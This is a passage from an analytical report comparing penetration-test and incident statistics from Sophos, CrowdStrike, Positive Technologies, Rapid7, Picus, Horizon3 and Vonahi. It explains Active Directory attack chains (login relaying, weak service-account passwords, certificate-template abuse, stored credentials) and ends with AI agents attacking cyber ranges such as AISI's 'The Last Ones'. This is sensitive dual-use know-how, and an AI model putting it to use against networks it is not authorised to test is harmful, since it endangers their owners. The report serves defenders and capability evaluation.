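The time until data theft is more useful for comparison with testers. In Sophos's cases, attackers copied data out of the network about 79 hours (a little over three days) after the attack began. Any who needed full control first must have gained it by then, which would make them about as fast as Positive Technologies' testers, but many probably did not need it. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports that a group CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. The group targets cloud services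 such as Microsoft 365, where a single employee's login may be enough.

Criminals often start with more access than testers. Stolen passwords and other compromised identities were the root cause of 67% of Sophos's cases, so many of the intruders began with a working login, unlike most of Rapid7's testers.

The victims in Sophos's data also tend to be smaller than the companies Positive Technologies tests, which include many of Russia's largest. Of the victims, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% had no more than 250. Criminals also work outside office hours. Of the 321 attacks since 2023 whose local starting time Sophos could establish, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

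Both firms' figures leave out attackers who failed early, much as an average over successful tests leaves out the failed ones. If defenders remove an intruder within the first hour, that intruder may never make an attempt on Active Directory, in which case Sophos's median doesn't include the intrusion. CrowdStrike's average covers only intruders who reached another system. Its 27-second figure is the fastest case recorded and has the same weakness as Positive Technologies' 10 minutes.

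Both firms report that attackers are getting faster, but they calculate the change differently. Sophos's median time fell by about 70%, from 11 hours to 3.4 hours. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, which implies that its average time fell by only about 40%, from about 48 minutes in 2024.

Part of the drop in Sophos's figures may come from a change in the cases it counts. *It Takes Less Than a Day for Attackers to Reach Active Directory* (2023) drew on Sophos's incident response cases from January to July 2023, and KBI.Media (2023) gives the time to reach Active Directory as about 16 hours. Sophos later added customers whose networks it monitors for attacks. IT Brief New Zealand attributes a fall in the time before detection, from four days to two, to this addition. By the 2026 edition, monitored customers supplied 69% of the cases. Sophos may notice an attempt on Active Directory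 sooner on a network it already monitors, which would shorten the median even if attackers were no faster.

Sophos found little sign that AI caused the drop. Its investigators confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a fake video that the recipient reported. CrowdStrike has since described much heavier use. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, was still citing the 29-minute average in September 2026. He also described an intrusion by a group called VAULT PANDA in which an AI agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. Meyers was speaking at his own company's conference. The published account does not establish whether the agent gained full control of a domain, so the 58 minutes can't be treated as a time to domain administrator.

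## How many steps it takes and how difficult they are

The average attack chain in Positive Technologies' reports grew from six steps in 2019 to nine in 2021–22 and about eleven in 2023. The 2023 average covers more of the attack than the 2019 one, and a long chain isn't necessarily difficult, so the increase may not mean that networks became harder to take over.

Positive Technologies counts an action as a step only if it yields data or privileges needed for the next one, so a password guess counts only if it produces a working login. The firm says the number of steps usually equals the number of weaknesses the attacker exploits one after another. The two numbers can differ because some ordinary actions also produce data the attacker needs next. In 2019, 47% of the testers' actions were things that users and administrators also do, such as creating an account or sending a request to the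 domain controller.

### Why the averages rose

Positive Technologies' *Penetration testing of corporate information systems* (2019) gives an even lower average, four steps, for tests in 2018. The four figures cover different things:

| Period of tests | Average steps | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | Full control in internal tests |
| 2019 | 6 | Chains to domain administrator in internal tests |
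| July 2021 to June 2022 | 9 | Chains to the highest privileges, possibly including entry from the internet |
| 2023 | About 11 | Chains to the highest privileges, including entry from the internet |

In 2023, getting into the network from the internet took four steps on average, which leaves about seven for the internal part. This is a rough estimate because more projects included an external test than an internal one. In 2019, the internal part took six steps. For 2021–22, Positive Technologies does not specify whether the nine steps include getting in from the internet, which also took four on average. The internal part took about five steps if they do and nine if they don't, so the number did not rise steadily from 2019 to 2023 in either case.

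In 2021–22, the average was nine steps, but one or two were enough for full control at more than half of the organizations. The shortest chain had one step at 14% of organizations, two at 43%, three to six at 32%, and seven or more at 11%.

The nine can't be an average of these shortest chains. Among 28 organizations, the percentages correspond to 4, 12, 9 and 3. Even if every chain in the three-to-six group had six steps, the first 25 organizations would contribute only:

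4 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 9 × 6 = 82 steps

If the average of nine steps covered only the shortest chain at each of the 28 organizations, the total would be 252 steps, and the last three organizations would need about 57 each. The average probably covers all the chains the testers found, about two per organization. In that case the longer chains must have averaged roughly 14 steps, unless the average also includes steps taken from outside that the shortest chains leave out.

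The average number of steps across all chains can rise even if the networks don't change. If testers find a two-step route and then document a 16-step alternative, the average for that network rises from two to nine, although an intruder can still use the two-step route. The same problem affects the external tests of 2023, in which Positive Technologies found that 27% of the chains into company networks had one or two steps, but 42% of the networks had at least one chain that short. The second figure better shows how exposed the companies were, because an intruder needs only one way in.

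Even a correct count of steps doesn't measure difficulty. Chains inside a network tend to be long because the attacker moves from computer to computer looking for a domain administrator's credentials, and each move may repeat the last one. Repeating an easy move takes little extra skill, though every step is another chance for something to go wrong. But in some networks in 2023, a single action gave the testers administrator privileges because the domain controllers still had Zerologon, a flaw Microsoft began fixing in 2020.

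### One attack chain, counted twice

In September 2025, PwC published an account of an internal test with few steps. The testers received a network connection, as a contractor or an unauthorized device might, but no login. They scanned the network and got replies from file servers, domain controllers and employees' computers, because nothing separated an unknown device from the important systems. They could also read the domain's usernames without logging in. They tried likely passwords on these accounts, only a few on each to avoid locking it, and one worked.

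The account was supposed to have few privileges, but it was a local administrator on several computers, with full control of those machines though not of the domain. A local administrator can read the passwords that Windows stores for programs that log in automatically. On one machine, the testers found, in readable form, the password of a domain administrator account that the company used to run the software that installs updates across its network.

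| Action | What it gave the testers | Remedy | A step if it yields needed data or privileges | A step if it yields a new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned the network | Addresses of servers and computers | Keep unknown devices away from important systems | Yes | No |
| Listed usernames | Accounts to try | Refuse anonymous requests for account lists | Yes | No |
| Guessed a password | An ordinary user's login | Let software generate the passwords | Yes | Yes |
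| Checked the account's rights | Computers it controlled | Remove local administrator rights that people don't need | Yes | No |
| Read a stored password | A domain administrator's login | Run the update software from a less powerful account | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **2** |

By Positive Technologies' definition, the attack has five steps, which is also the number of weaknesses involved. A firm that counted only newly captured accounts would report two steps for the same attack. Step counts from different firms, or from a company network and a cyber range, can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same rule.

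The remedies also differ in how much they would have helped. Refusing anonymous requests might only have slowed the testers, since many of the usernames followed a predictable pattern. Moving the update software to a less powerful account would have denied them the domain administrator's password, though they might have found another elsewhere.

Neither counting rule includes failed attempts, and Rapid7's *PenTales* recounts a test with many of them. Two testers spent the first few days capturing logins on the local network and passing them to other machines. They gained administrator access to some of these machines, but security software blocked what they tried to do there. They found servers without critical updates but agreed with the client not to attack them, because the attack had about an even chance of crashing a server. They broke into another machine through a web application's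 management console. The client's monitoring caught this and quickly cut off their access. They also failed to crack the password hashes they had collected.

The testers then stopped trying to avoid detection. They used one of the captured logins to try to read stored credentials from every computer in the domain with file sharing switched on. The security software stopped most attempts, but on a few machines the testers obtained hashes they could log in with. Using one of these hashes, they found a faulty setting in the company's certificate service and exploited it to request a login certificate in a domain administrator's name. They used the certificate to obtain that administrator's password hash.

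Rapid7's chain has about five steps by Positive Technologies' definition: passing on a captured login, reading a stored hash, finding the faulty setting, obtaining the certificate, and exchanging it for the administrator's hash. PwC's chain has the same number, but Rapid7's testers had to abandon at least four other approaches and needed much more judgment about what to try next.

The company's certificate service had a second fault that let ordinary users change settings and so create the first fault. If the company had fixed only the first, the attack chain would have been one step longer and still ended in full control. An organization can therefore fix a real weakness and see a longer chain in its next test without being much safer.

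### The weaknesses that recur

Several weaknesses from these two tests also appear in the firms' totals. The most common one in Rapid7's internal tests from June 2019 to June 2020 was unsigned file-sharing traffic. Computers that share files can sign their messages to prove who sent them. If a machine doesn't require signatures, an attacker can pass a captured login on to it, as Rapid7's Ted Raffle did at the energy or utility company. Requiring signatures on every machine prevents this, but in 2020 Windows required them by default only on domain controllers. Some non-Microsoft systems didn't support them, and administrators sometimes turned them off while troubleshooting and forgot to turn them back on.

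Attackers get the login attempts from spoofable name lookups, which came second in Rapid7's list. Weak service-account passwords, which attackers can guess from Kerberos tickets, came third. An attacker can combine all three weaknesses by answering a misdirected lookup, capturing a login, using it on a machine that doesn't check signatures, and then collecting tickets for more powerful accounts.

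Rapid7's percentages look much lower than Positive Technologies', but the firms seem to use different denominators. Rapid7 gives 14% for unsigned traffic, 13.2% for name lookups, 10.8% for service-account passwords, 8% for missing critical patches and 5.2% for obsolete software. These equal exactly 35, 33, 27, 20 and 13 out of 250, but they don't fit the roughly 55 internal tests in that year's data. They are more likely shares of about 250 weaknesses that Rapid7's testers reported, or between four and five per test, although Rapid7 describes the 5.2% as a share of engagements.

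If no test listed the same weakness twice, the counts can be turned into approximate shares of tests:

| Weakness | Positive Technologies, share of companies or systems | Rapid7 2019–20, share of reported weaknesses | Rapid7 2019–20, estimated share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned file-sharing traffic | Not given | 14% | 64% |
| Spoofable name lookups | 86% (2018) | 13.2% | 60% |
| Weak service-account passwords | 61% (2019), 36% (2021–22) | 10.8% | 49% |
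| Credentials left in memory | 68% (2021–22) | Fourth most common | Not known |
| Missing patches | 60% with critical or high-risk cases of outdated software (2021–22) | 8% for critical patches | 36% |
| Reused local passwords | Not given | Not given | Not known |
| Misconfigured certificate services | Not given | Not given | Not known |

On this estimate, weak service-account passwords were about as common among Rapid7's clients as among Positive Technologies'. The fall in Positive Technologies' figure, from 14 of 23 companies to about 10 of 28, could be due to chance. Its figures for service-account passwords and credentials in memory also count only successful attacks, so they leave out companies where the weakness existed but the testers didn't need it.

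The unclear denominator also makes an apparent improvement uncertain. According to Dark Reading, testers in Rapid7's 2019 data could pass on captured logins only about 15% of the time, which Tod Beardsley of Rapid7 took to mean that companies had become more aware of signing. But Rapid7 used the same list of weaknesses in 2019 and 2020, so the 15% may also be a share of reported weaknesses. If so, most of the companies could still have had the problem.

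#### Passwords in memory, in files and on many machines

Positive Technologies' testers read credentials from a computer's memory at 68% of organizations in 2021–22, and at 79% they found credentials in ordinary files.

Windows has for years had defenses against attackers who read credentials from memory. Administrators can put powerful accounts in the Protected Users group, and newer versions of Windows can isolate the part of memory that holds credentials. In 2019, Positive Technologies found that companies rarely used the group. Antivirus software didn't stop the testers from copying the memory, and only one client's security team received an alert.

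Reused local passwords make a single stolen credential far more useful. In Raffle's test, one local administrator password worked on nearly half of the machines.

Microsoft's remedy for reused passwords is a tool that gives each machine a different password and stores it in Active Directory. It only works if the company restricts who can read the stored passwords, and in 2019 any domain user could read them at many of the companies Positive Technologies tested. None of the reports states how often testers found reused passwords. Positive Technologies' testers logged in directly with stolen hashes at 93% of organizations in 2021–22, but that figure doesn't measure reuse, because an attacker can do this even when the password is unique.

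Several of these weaknesses come from weak passwords. In 2021–22, the testers guessed or cracked passwords at every organization, most often by trying a few popular ones on many accounts. Positive Technologies found that guessing or cracking played a part in 56% of internal chains and 72% of projects in 2023. Rapid7 recommends having software generate and store passwords instead of letting people choose them, which protects against both guessing and cracking.

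#### Certificate services and missing patches

Users can log in to a Windows network with a certificate instead of a password. Many organizations issue certificates through a Microsoft service, which uses templates to define who may request which kind. If a template is badly configured, an ordinary user can request a certificate in an administrator's name, as in the Rapid7 test. Organizations can prevent this by limiting who can request such certificates, who can choose the name on them, and who can edit the templates.

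Positive Technologies' 2023 report describes another route, in which the testers exploited a certificate service that accepted logins relayed from elsewhere. Microsoft publishes settings that prevent this. The report uses the case to show how minor faults combine. Only 6% of the internal projects had a configuration fault that the firm rated critical, but several less serious faults together could still give an attacker full control. A company that repairs only its critical faults may therefore remain open to this kind of attack.

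Missing patches are easier to recognize, and some stay missing for years. The best-known example is MS17-010, Microsoft's 2017 update for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used to spread. Positive Technologies found the flaw on a third of the systems it tested in 2018 and at 30% of companies in 2019. In Rapid7's 2019 data, 11% of client sites lacked patches for very old and extremely critical flaws.

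At one company in the 2018 tests, the testers used this flaw to take over a server and read passwords from its memory. One password belonged to an administrator of the machines that hosted the company's virtual servers, including a domain controller. They copied the domain controller's virtual disk and extracted the password hashes of the domain's users. The company could have prevented the server takeover by installing the update, or the password theft by putting its privileged accounts in the Protected Users group, which that version of Windows already supported.

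These detailed frequencies are several years old, and companies may have fixed some of the weaknesses since. But the general pattern seems to have lasted. In 2025, Vonahi Security still named configuration weaknesses and missing patches as the main causes in its automated tests.

### Who decides what is simple

Positive Technologies rates how complex each chain is, and it reports how many organizations had at least one simple route to full control:

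| Period of tests | Organizations with a simple route | Approximate count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61% | 14 of 23 | 41–78% |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 57% | 16 of 28 | 39–73% |
| 2023 | 38% | 6 of 16 | 18–61% |

The firm's own experts judge how difficult a route is, considering the skill an attacker would need and the number of actions. A simple route requires only basic knowledge of attacking computer systems, publicly available attack programs and automated tools. One example from 2023 combines two flaws in Microsoft's mail server, both with public attack programs. One flaw lets an attacker run programs on the server, and the other lets them gain higher privileges.

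PwC's chain would probably count as simple despite its five steps, because the testers needed only network access, a common password and an account with too many privileges. Rapid7's chain is harder to classify, because each technique was well known but a beginner might have given up after the security software blocked the first few days' work.

The ratings have some weaknesses. The reports don't describe any outside check of them, or whether two of the firm's experts would rate the same chain alike. A difficult attack can become simple once somebody publishes a program that carries it out, so an unchanged network could get a worse rating a year later. The testers also don't try to find every route. If they reach full control by a complex chain, they may miss a simpler one, so the true share of organizations with a simple route could be higher than the published share.

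#### The two figures for 2023

The summary of the 2023 report contradicts its chapter on internal tests, which reports simple routes in only 38% of projects and routes of medium complexity in another 50%. The summary states that a low-skilled attacker could get into 63% of organizations from outside, and that a low-skilled insider could gain full control at "a similar proportion". Positive Technologies repeated both claims in its press release.

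The summary may have mistakenly given the share of organizations without a simple route as the share with one. Six of 16 projects is 37.5%, and the other ten are 62.5%, which rounds to 63%.

The summary may also use "low-skilled" more loosely than the chapters use "simple". If a low-skilled insider could manage half of the eight medium routes as well as the six simple ones, the total would again be ten of 16. This explanation fits the other contradictions in the reports better. For attacks from outside in 2023, the figure is 63% in the summary and 58% in the body of the report. The gap was wider in 2021–22, when Positive Technologies claimed in its summary that a low-skilled attacker could get into 84% of organizations but found low-complexity routes at only 53%. All the summary figures are higher than the share of simple routes, though none of the reports defines a broader category that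 would produce them.

The 38% is the safer figure because it comes with stated criteria and fits the other results in the same chapter, but it doesn't prove that networks improved. In the two earlier periods together, 30 of 51 organizations (59%) had a simple route. If the true rate had still been 59% in 2023, a sample of 16 projects would have included six or fewer with a simple route about 7% of the time. The samples also cover different companies, and the 2023 sample has fewer of Russia's largest.

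Companies without a simple route did not necessarily have good security. Positive Technologies rated protection as low in 13 of the 16 internal projects of 2023 (81%), and in at least seven of those 13 the testers found no simple route. The rating also depends on the number of chains and the importance of the systems they reach, so a company can score badly even if taking over its network requires some skill.

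## What automated testing products report

Automated testing products have lower reported success rates than human testers but faster record times. Picus's software reached domain administrator at 40% of the organizations it tested in the first half of 2024 and, on the most likely reading of press accounts, at 22% a year later. Human testers gained full control in about two-thirds or more of their internal tests. Horizon3's software once achieved what the company calls a critical impact in 60 seconds.

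Of the three vendors, only Picus publishes something close to a domain compromise rate. Horizon3 publishes counts of what its software achieved, and Vonahi publishes rankings of weaknesses.

### How the software attacks

A customer starts the software inside the network and chooses which systems it may attack. Some customers also supply an ordinary user's login. The software then lists the computers it can reach and the services they run. Horizon3's NodeZero also uses BloodHound, a program that shows which accounts can control which computers, according to the company's *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025).

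The software next looks for credentials and uses each one to reach more machines, much as human testers do. The typical path in Picus Security's *Uncovering Critical Defensive Gaps with Automated Penetration Testing Software* begins with copying a user's password hash from a computer and cracking it, so a strong password would stop it early. Picus's product looks for the shortest route to the goal, which it chooses with a component the company describes as AI-driven.

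These products attack live networks, where crashing a server can be expensive. In a survey of nearly 800 security managers and practitioners for Horizon3, about one in five hesitated to imitate real attacks because of such risks. A customer can therefore exclude fragile machines or disruptive techniques. Picus Security describes its 2025 simulations as safe for live networks but doesn't explain in its announcement which actions it left out.

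Each action in an automated penetration test depends on the one before, so a single obstacle can end the attack. *Why Your Automated Pentesting Tool Just Hit a Wall*, a sponsored article by Picus engineer Hacioglu, contrasts this with breach and attack simulation, which runs thousands of separate actions. If the defenses block one simulated method of stealing data, the simulation tries another. An automated penetration test that fails at its first step may never reach the 20 techniques it has for moving between machines.

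### What Picus's percentages count

For 2024, Picus reports that its software gained domain administrator rights in 24% of simulated attack scenarios, and in at least one scenario at 40% of organizations. Picus defines the first figure as a share of scenarios and the second as a share of organizations, so an organization that lost its domain in one of five scenarios would add one success and four failures to the 24% figure but count fully toward the 40%.

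The 40% is therefore the better figure to compare with human testers' results, although the software had several chances at some organizations. The attacker in these tests already had initial access to the network, according to Picus Security's *40% of Environments are Vulnerable to Full Take Over* (2024).

The 2025 figures are less certain because press accounts describe them differently. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly half of enterprises tested had passwords cracked in Picus Security report* (2025) reports that "domain administrator compromises" fell from 24% to 19% and "access to domain admin accounts" fell from 40% to 22%. Quinn, in *Half of All Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking*, writes that 19% of simulations ended in full compromise and "another 22%" allowed administrator access.

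Quinn's wording suggests two separate groups that add up to 41%. That doesn't fit the 2024 definitions, under which an organization counts toward the 40% if any scenario there succeeded. If Picus kept those definitions, its software succeeded in 19% of scenarios and at 22% of organizations in 2025. Neither number appears in Picus's press release for that year.

The rate for scenarios fell by about a fifth (from 24% to 19%), but the rate for organizations fell by almost half (from 40% to 22%). If every organization ran the same number of scenarios, those that lost their domain at least once would have lost it in 60% of their scenarios in 2024 (24/40) and 86% in 2025 (19/22). Organizations may have run fewer scenarios each in 2025, which would bring the two rates closer together, since they would be identical if each organization ran only one. Fewer scenarios would also give the software fewer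 chances to find a route, so less testing may explain part of the fall in the rate for organizations. SiliconANGLE attributes that fall to better network segmentation and stronger defenses against movement between machines.

Picus's announcements and its explanation of the 2024 figures don't give the number of organizations behind these percentages. Its headline totals, 136 million simulated attacks in the 2024 edition and 160 million in 2025, don't help to judge how reliable the percentages are, because they cover more than complete attacks on a domain. They include everything customers ran on Picus's platform, including breach and attack simulation.

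If the data covered 50 organizations in each year, the 95% ranges would be 28–54% for 2024 and 13–35% for 2025, so the fall could be partly or wholly chance. With 500 in each year, the ranges would be far apart.

#### More cracked passwords, fewer lost domains

While the domain administrator figures fell, the share of environments in which Picus's software cracked at least one password hash rose from 25% to 46%. Picus announced this as "46% of Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking", which mistakes a share of environments for a share of passwords. A company with 10,000 passwords counts toward the 46% even if the software cracks only one. The Hacker News' *Weak Passwords and Compromised Accounts* (2025), which Picus contributed, states the result correctly and attributes it to weak passwords and outdated hashing methods.

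The two trends are compatible because a cracked password may belong to a user with few privileges. Rapid7's testers also captured logins in several 2018 tests without gaining control of the network.

#### The 2026 edition

Picus published its 2026 edition in August, with results from more than 338 million simulated attacks in the first half of the year. Two articles about it, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) and *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026), don't give a new domain administrator rate, so the 2025 figures are the latest that can be compared.

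In the new edition, defenses blocked only 37% of actions by an attacker who had already logged in, compared with 69% of all simulated attacks. They blocked conspicuous actions much more often than quiet ones, stopping about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by starting a service on it but only about 10% of attempts to explore the network or collect data. Mitchell reports that simulated attackers could often list the domain's contents and collect credential material with little resistance.

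These percentages describe single actions, so they can't be converted into a domain compromise rate. They suggest that software can often gather a lot of information about a network and still fail to exploit it.

### Horizon3's counts

Horizon3 reports 3,293 domain compromises from more than 50,000 tests in 2024, or about 6.6 per 100 tests. This is not a domain compromise rate, because many of the tests were not meant to take over a domain. In January 2025, the only month for which Horizon3 gives a breakdown, 3,628 of 6,342 operations (57%) were internal penetration tests. The rest included external tests, password audits and inventories of systems visible from the internet.

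If the mix was the same in 2024, customers ran about 28,600 internal tests that year, and the 3,293 compromises equal 11.5% of that number. The share of internal tests that compromised a domain could be lower, because one test can compromise several domains, or higher, if Horizon3 counted a compromise only once when later tests repeated it.

The share of customers who had a domain compromised is even harder to estimate. Horizon3 reports an average of ten days between tests and a median of six. A customer testing every ten days would run about 36 tests a year, so about 1,400 such customers could account for all 50,000 tests. The 3,293 compromises could then mean that almost every customer had a domain compromised about twice, or that a few hundred customers had theirs compromised many times.

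#### What happens in 14 hours

Horizon3's NodeZero took 14 hours on average to reach a critical impact, and 60 seconds at the fastest. Horizon3 gives domain administrator access as an example, but the category is much broader. Of nearly 765,000 critical impacts in 2024, 54% were compromised machines, 23% were exposures of sensitive data, and fewer than one in 200 were domain compromises.

The 14-hour average therefore can't be read as a time to domain administrator, and the 60-second case may not have involved domain administrator access. Horizon3 does not publish the distribution of times, a separate average for domain compromises, or the share of tests that achieved no critical impact. If the average excludes those tests, it has the same bias as an average of only a human team's successful tests.

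Horizon3 compares its 14 hours with manual tests, which it says take five to ten days on networks of fewer than 500 machines and more than four weeks on networks of thousands. The manual figures appear to cover entire tests. A human tester on a ten-day contract may take over a machine on the first morning, so the comparison exaggerates the software's advantage.

#### Credentials and known flaws

NodeZero copied stored credentials from customers' systems 28,866 times in 2024. It also took over 21,592 ordinary domain user accounts, more than six for every domain compromise. A single test can copy many credentials or take over many accounts, so these counts don't measure how many customers were affected.

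The software also exploited 229 known vulnerabilities a total of 99,924 times. Of these, 170 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers already exploit. Customers could have removed most of this exposure by installing updates, but 53% of the practitioners in Horizon3's survey admitted to delaying them.

#### A customer's before and after

Horizon3 describes one customer in detail, a supplier of materials to the aerospace, marine, military and medical sectors. In May 2024, NodeZero started on its internal network without a login, took over a domain and gained access to 23% of the user accounts. The company then repaired weaknesses and ran a second internal test:

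| Result | First test | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised credentials | 893 | 225 |
| Compromised machines | 84 | 13 |
| Critical impacts | 477 | 56 |

The case shows that software can take over a real company's domain without being given a login. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Horizon3 chose it from thousands of tests to promote its product. The same caution applies to any customer story in which a vendor advertises how many minutes its software needed. Horizon3 also doesn't state whether the follow-up test took over the domain again, which would matter more to the customer than the number of machines.

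### Vonahi's common findings

Vonahi's published summaries give no domain compromise rate and no times, only the weaknesses its software finds most often. In Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings 2024* (2024), the company drew on its latest 3,000 tests. For 2025 it used more than 50,000, yet Vonahi Security listed the same ten weaknesses in the same order:

| Rank | Weakness | Remedy |
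|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Spoofable name lookups (three protocols) | Switch the protocols off |
| 4 | Computers accept network settings from an impostor through IPv6, the newer internet addressing system | Block unauthorized sources of these settings |
| 5 | Outdated versions of Windows | Upgrade or isolate the machines |
| 6 | A login bypass in the interface for managing servers remotely | Confine the interface to a separate network |
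| 7 | BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Windows remote access | Install the update |
| 8 | Reused local administrator passwords | Give every machine its own password |
| 9 | EternalBlue, the flaw that MS17-010 repairs | Install the update |
| 10 | A 2018 flaw in Dell's server management software | Install the update |

The identical order could mean that customers' networks hardly changed, or that the ranking mostly reflects what the software checks for. Vonahi Security reports the top three weaknesses as a group in more than half of environments, which seems to mean that each of those environments had at least one of them. That share is close to the 60% estimate from Rapid7's human tests in 2019–20. Reused local passwords are also on the list, so the software still finds them regularly, but the list has no percentage for them.

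None of these findings shows that the software gained control of a domain, because a weakness may lead only to a login the software can't use.

It is unclear what the total of 50,000 covers. The Hacker News' *Network Pentest Findings* (2025) reports that vPenTest ran over 10,000 internal tests in 2024, so the larger total may include external tests or cover more than one year. *Top 10 pentest findings attackers love to exploit*, a notice for a later webinar from Vonahi's parent company, Kaseya, refers to "the last 50,000" tests without giving dates.

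### Why software has lower rates and faster records

The faster records may reflect how many networks the vendors test. If software or a skilled person could achieve a critical impact within a minute on one network in 500, a vendor with 1,400 customers would have a 94% chance of testing at least one such network, compared with about 13% for a firm with 67 projects, roughly Positive Technologies' total. Software also runs overnight and without pauses for reading results, but the number of networks alone could account for the record.

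The lower success rates are harder to explain, and the explanation probably differs between Horizon3 and Picus.

#### Testing the same network again

Repeated tests could account for most of Horizon3's low figure. If every customer lost the domain in the first test, repaired the weakness and then passed 19 more tests in the same year, the software would have taken over every customer's domain but succeeded in only 5% of tests. Human testers rarely return every week, so repairs lower their success rates much less.

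Picus calculates its rate for organizations differently, counting an organization if at least one scenario succeeds. Repeating tests within the six months can therefore only raise the rate. But customers who fixed their weaknesses before January may pass every test in the period, which would lower it.

This could even explain the fall from 40% to 22%. Picus presented the automated penetration tests as a new feature of its 2024 edition, so many of the customers were probably new to them. As an invented example, suppose the software can take control of 65% of networks it has never tested and 10% of networks whose owners have fixed the problems it found earlier. The overall rate would be about 40% if 55% of customers were new, and about 22% if 22% were new. The published rate would then fall by almost half even though untested networks were just as weak as before.

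A clean repeat test is also ambiguous. Hacioglu says new findings stop appearing by the fourth or fifth run, and The Hacker News' *Your Automated Pentest Looks Clean* (2026), which promotes a Picus webinar, gives the third or fourth. Neither article provides data. Picus has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells attack simulation as a supplement to automated penetration testing.

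If a customer closes the route the software usually takes, the software could plausibly stop there even though other routes remain open. Horizon3 reports that later tests confirmed customers had fixed 95% of the cases in which NodeZero copied credentials, but some of those tests may have failed at an earlier step and never reached the credentials.

#### Fewer alternatives

Automated testing products can choose only from the techniques their makers have built in and the customer permits, while human testers can invent a new approach when one fails. In one of Rapid7's tests, the testers gave up on at least four approaches before they gained full control through a faulty certificate setting.

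A simple calculation shows how much alternatives can matter. If each technique gets past the defenses 10% of the time, and the techniques succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of k techniques works is:

1 − 0.9ᵏ

If each technique has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 10% with one technique, 41% with five and 88% with 20. The real benefit of having more techniques is smaller, because a security product that blocks one technique often blocks similar ones. But an attack needs several successful steps, so even a modest disadvantage at each step lowers the overall success rate considerably.

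Safety settings further reduce the number of alternatives. They explain only part of the difference, because human testers also avoid attacks that could crash a server. But human testers can discuss a risky attack with the client or find a safer one.

#### Scope and starting position

Some customers start tests from parts of the network where the software should fail. Moravian University runs four NodeZero scenarios, according to its director of information security. One begins in the middle of the network, where the software can reach everything, and others begin among different groups of users. Some use a supplied login. If a test can't get beyond a student network, the university may have confirmed that its segmentation works, but the test still counts as a failure in the software's overall success rate.

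The starting position probably doesn't explain Picus's lower rate, since its software had, if anything, an easier start than Rapid7's testers. Picus's simulated attacker already has initial access, and copying a password hash from a computer usually requires control of that computer. Most of Rapid7's testers began with only a network connection.

#### Different customers

Companies that buy automated tests may have better-protected networks than other companies. Horizon3 reports that 40% of its customers test at least weekly, whereas 26% of the organizations in its survey run penetration tests more than once a year. Customers who test every week probably take fixing vulnerabilities more seriously than most. But Horizon3 describes its customers as organizations of all sizes, and some may have chosen software because they couldn't afford a human team.

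Publishers also differ in which tests they count. Positive Technologies leaves out projects with significant restrictions, while the vendors' totals seem to include every test their customers ran. Leaving out restricted tests would raise the software's rates too.

Picus's 40% is probably the best available estimate of what automated testing software achieved on networks where it had seldom been used before. That is well below the 67% and 76% that Rapid7's testers achieved. Limited techniques and active defenses are the most likely reasons for the remaining gap, but the published figures can't show how much each contributes.

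### Data that would separate the causes

The vendors could answer several of these questions from records they probably already have:

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Repairs after earlier tests | Domain compromise rates for each customer's first test, second test and so on |
| Narrow scope | Rates for tests in which the software could attack the whole domain |
| Starting position | Separate rates for tests with and without a supplied login |
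| Safety settings | Rates by the techniques the customer allowed |
| Active defenses | The step at which each failed test stopped, and what blocked it |

Results from first tests would be the most useful, because repairs can't yet have affected the results. Horizon3 reports that NodeZero found between 5 and 21 critical impacts on average in its first tests of large networks, but doesn't say how many of these tests took over a domain.

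The only way to remove differences between customers from the comparison is to have software and people attack the same networks. Half of the organizations would start with the software and half with the human team, and nobody would repair anything until both had finished. Suppose that, in 100 networks, the human testers reach domain administrator in 70 and the software in 40, including five where the humans failed. The humans would then have succeeded in 35 networks where the software failed. Researchers could trace the humans' successful routes through those 35 to see whether the software lacked a technique, was configured not to use it, or had it but failed to connect it to the rest of the attack.

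## Purpose-built ranges and what AI agents achieve on them

On a cyber range, every attacker can face the same network, which never happens in the published company tests. The best AI agents now succeed in most attempts on some ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", and by July 2026 the two most successful models had completed the whole attack in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts each. Ranges are easier than company networks in some ways and harder in others, so these results can't be read as domain compromise rates.

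An AI agent here is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands on a computer with access to the range. The model reads the output of each command before writing the next one.

### Three kinds of range

| | GOAD | MHBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Orange Cyberdefense | Carnegie Mellon University | AISI, with SpecterOps |
| Size | Several machines in linked domains | 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines | About 20 machines in four subnets |
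| Planted weaknesses | Faulty settings and exposed passwords in Active Directory | Publicly known weaknesses, some copied from real attacks | An attack chain of 32 steps |
| What counts as success | Each researcher decides | Capturing at least one critical asset | Completing all 32 steps, with partial credit for fewer |

As far as the published accounts show, nobody was trying to stop the attacker in any of the tests on these three ranges.

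The security company Orange Cyberdefense published Game of Active Directory (GOAD) for anyone to download. It imitates an organization with several linked domains, and many of its weaknesses also turn up in penetration tests. It also simulates user activity, so waiting can sometimes help an attacker. Happe and Cito chose GOAD for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) partly because chance and timing affect attacks on it, as they do on a live network.

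*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the Carnegie Mellon networks, a collection called MHBench that draws on reports of real attacks, standard network designs and earlier research. One network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers used a software flaw that had been public for two months to take over two web servers. On one server they found readable passwords, which they used to copy data from 48 databases. Equifax could have blocked the takeover by repairing the flaw, and the copying by not storing passwords in readable form.

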